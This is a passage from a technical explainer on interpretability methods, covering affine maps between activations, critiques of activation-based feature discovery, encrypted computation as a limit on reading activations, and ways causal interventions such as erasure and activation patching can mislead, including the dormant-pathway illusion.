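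Translation did worse when question *A* had nothing to do with the image. When *A* was "What is the capital of France?", translation made LLaVA-OneVision answer "two" for almost every image. A rotation with one scale factor gave the correct number in five of seven cases. So the activations under the question about France probably already contained information about the number of people, and the rotation moved this information to directions that later layers could use.

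The lack of a random control matters less here, because disruption alone is unlikely to produce the correct number for each image, though it could raise a general measure of change. But the more flexible transformations don't show how the model itself responds to a new question. With 4,096 dimensions, the matrix *M* has almost 17 million entries. It can act as a probe that reads emotion from the activations under the topic question, then writes it where the model would represent it under the emotion question. For this to work, emotion must be linearly readable under the topic question and usable under the emotion question. The model need not perform this transformation itself, since it computes its activations from the prompt in each run. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the affine map as an approximation for the set of inputs as a whole.

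### Features of the activations or of the model?

Some interpretability researchers object to using methods such as clustering and PCA on one layer's activations in isolation to find directions to intervene on. They argue that these methods find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model uses in later computations.

Suppose a model receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, but in all available data the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve. An analysis of the activations will find the curve, which is a fact about the data that the model has never learned. Such an analysis can also miss a variable that the model uses. For example, ten neurons might together approximate the square of a number, with the next step reading only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. That direction can be identified from the next step's weights, but not from the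 activations alone.

The paper's third example resembles the problem of separating topic from format. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A method that describes each activation with as few features as possible will find the four combinations. Cutting Ward's tree for the twelve prompts into four groups likewise gives "multiple-choice law questions" and the three other combinations of topic and format, even if the model treats topic and format as separate variables.

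An intervention won't necessarily show whether the model uses two variables, topic and format, or their four combinations. Moving an activation from the centre of one combination's cluster to the centre of another's changes the output as expected in both cases. A better test is to find the format direction with law prompts, then check whether moving activations only along that direction also changes the output's format for cooking prompts.

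The critics suggest using more information about the model, such as its weights or the activations of several layers together. A reply agreed with much of their argument but pointed out that researchers can't tell from weights alone what a model's categories refer to. The same weights could separate *A* from *B* safely in one setting and dangerously in another. The reply added that neither approach shows whether the model lacks a concept it ought to have. Both points seem right, and they are reasons to combine the two approaches. The critique applies mainly to searches without labels, but a probe can also find a property of the data that the model doesn't use.

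Activations reveal even less in the encrypted computation that Lampinen and colleagues describe. Take two bits, *f* and *g*, and hide each by adding a random key bit, *k* or *m*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Adding the hidden bits gives

$$(f + k) + (g + m) = (f + g) + (k + m)$$

The result encodes whether *f* and *g* differ, encrypted with a new key. A system can therefore compute whether they differ without ever containing *f* or *g* in readable form. Homomorphic encryption extends this from addition to arbitrary computations. In such a system, changing a hidden state could ruin the output, which would show that the output depends on the state but not what the state represents.

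Because encrypted computation is slow, Lampinen and colleagues think practical pressures may favour simpler formats. For cases less extreme than encryption, they recommend starting from a full description of the model's behaviour. If moving the activations along any of the known directions never changes one of the model's abilities, the researcher knows a variable is still missing.

### When interventions mislead

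Erasing one variable can damage another that correlates with it. In the earlier example, 90% of law prompts were multiple-choice and 90% of cooking prompts were free-form, so the difference between the average multiple-choice and free-form activations includes part of the topic. Erasing the direction of that difference would lower the accuracy of the best topic probe from 96% to about 65%. If the model then answered law questions badly, the researcher might blame the loss of format when the cause was the loss of topic information. Erasing a direction computed from crossed prompts would avoid this, because a probe could still identify the topic of 92% of prompts.

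Interventions can also create activations that no prompt would produce. If multiple-choice and free-form prompts sit at +5 and −5 along the format direction, erasure moves both to 0, where the model may never have had an activation in training. A swap inserts an activation from a real prompt, but that activation can contradict the other tokens. For example, the last token might encode multiple choice while the earlier tokens still contain a free-form question.

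An intervention may have no effect because the model has a backup route. If the researcher erases format only at the last token, attention in a later layer can copy it again from the answer options. Makelov and colleagues also cite work by McGrath and colleagues on components that are normally inactive but take over when an earlier one stops working. Erasing the variable at all tokens and in several layers blocks some of these routes but does more damage to everything else.

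Makelov and colleagues discovered an error in the opposite direction, in which swapping appears to show that a model uses a variable at a place where it doesn't. Suppose that one coordinate is +5 for multiple-choice prompts and −5 for free-form ones, but nothing later in the model reads it. A second coordinate could switch the answer to multiple choice, but is 0 for every prompt. Neither plays any part in how the model normally handles format. Now combine them into a single direction:

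$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The multiple-choice prompt is at (5, 0) and the free-form prompt at (−5, 0), so their positions along *v* are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $-5/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping gives

$$(-5, 0) + \frac{10}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 5)$$

The swap changes the second coordinate from 0 to 5, and the model answers as if the prompt were multiple choice. The difference in the first coordinate causes the swap to activate a *dormant pathway* through the second.

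Such combinations are easy to find inside feed-forward blocks. In the smallest GPT-2, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 directions among the neurons have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used Geiger and colleagues' search method to find a direction of this kind in a task where a model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Swapping activations along it seemed to show that a feed-forward layer encoded the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that the model does use in the same task.

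A comparison with random directions won't reveal the illusion, because the combined direction changes the answer and most random ones don't. For a feed-forward block, the researcher can remove the part of *v* that the output weights map to zero and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0 for both prompts, so the swap changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to this problem, but they still recommend evidence about how the model produces and uses the variable.
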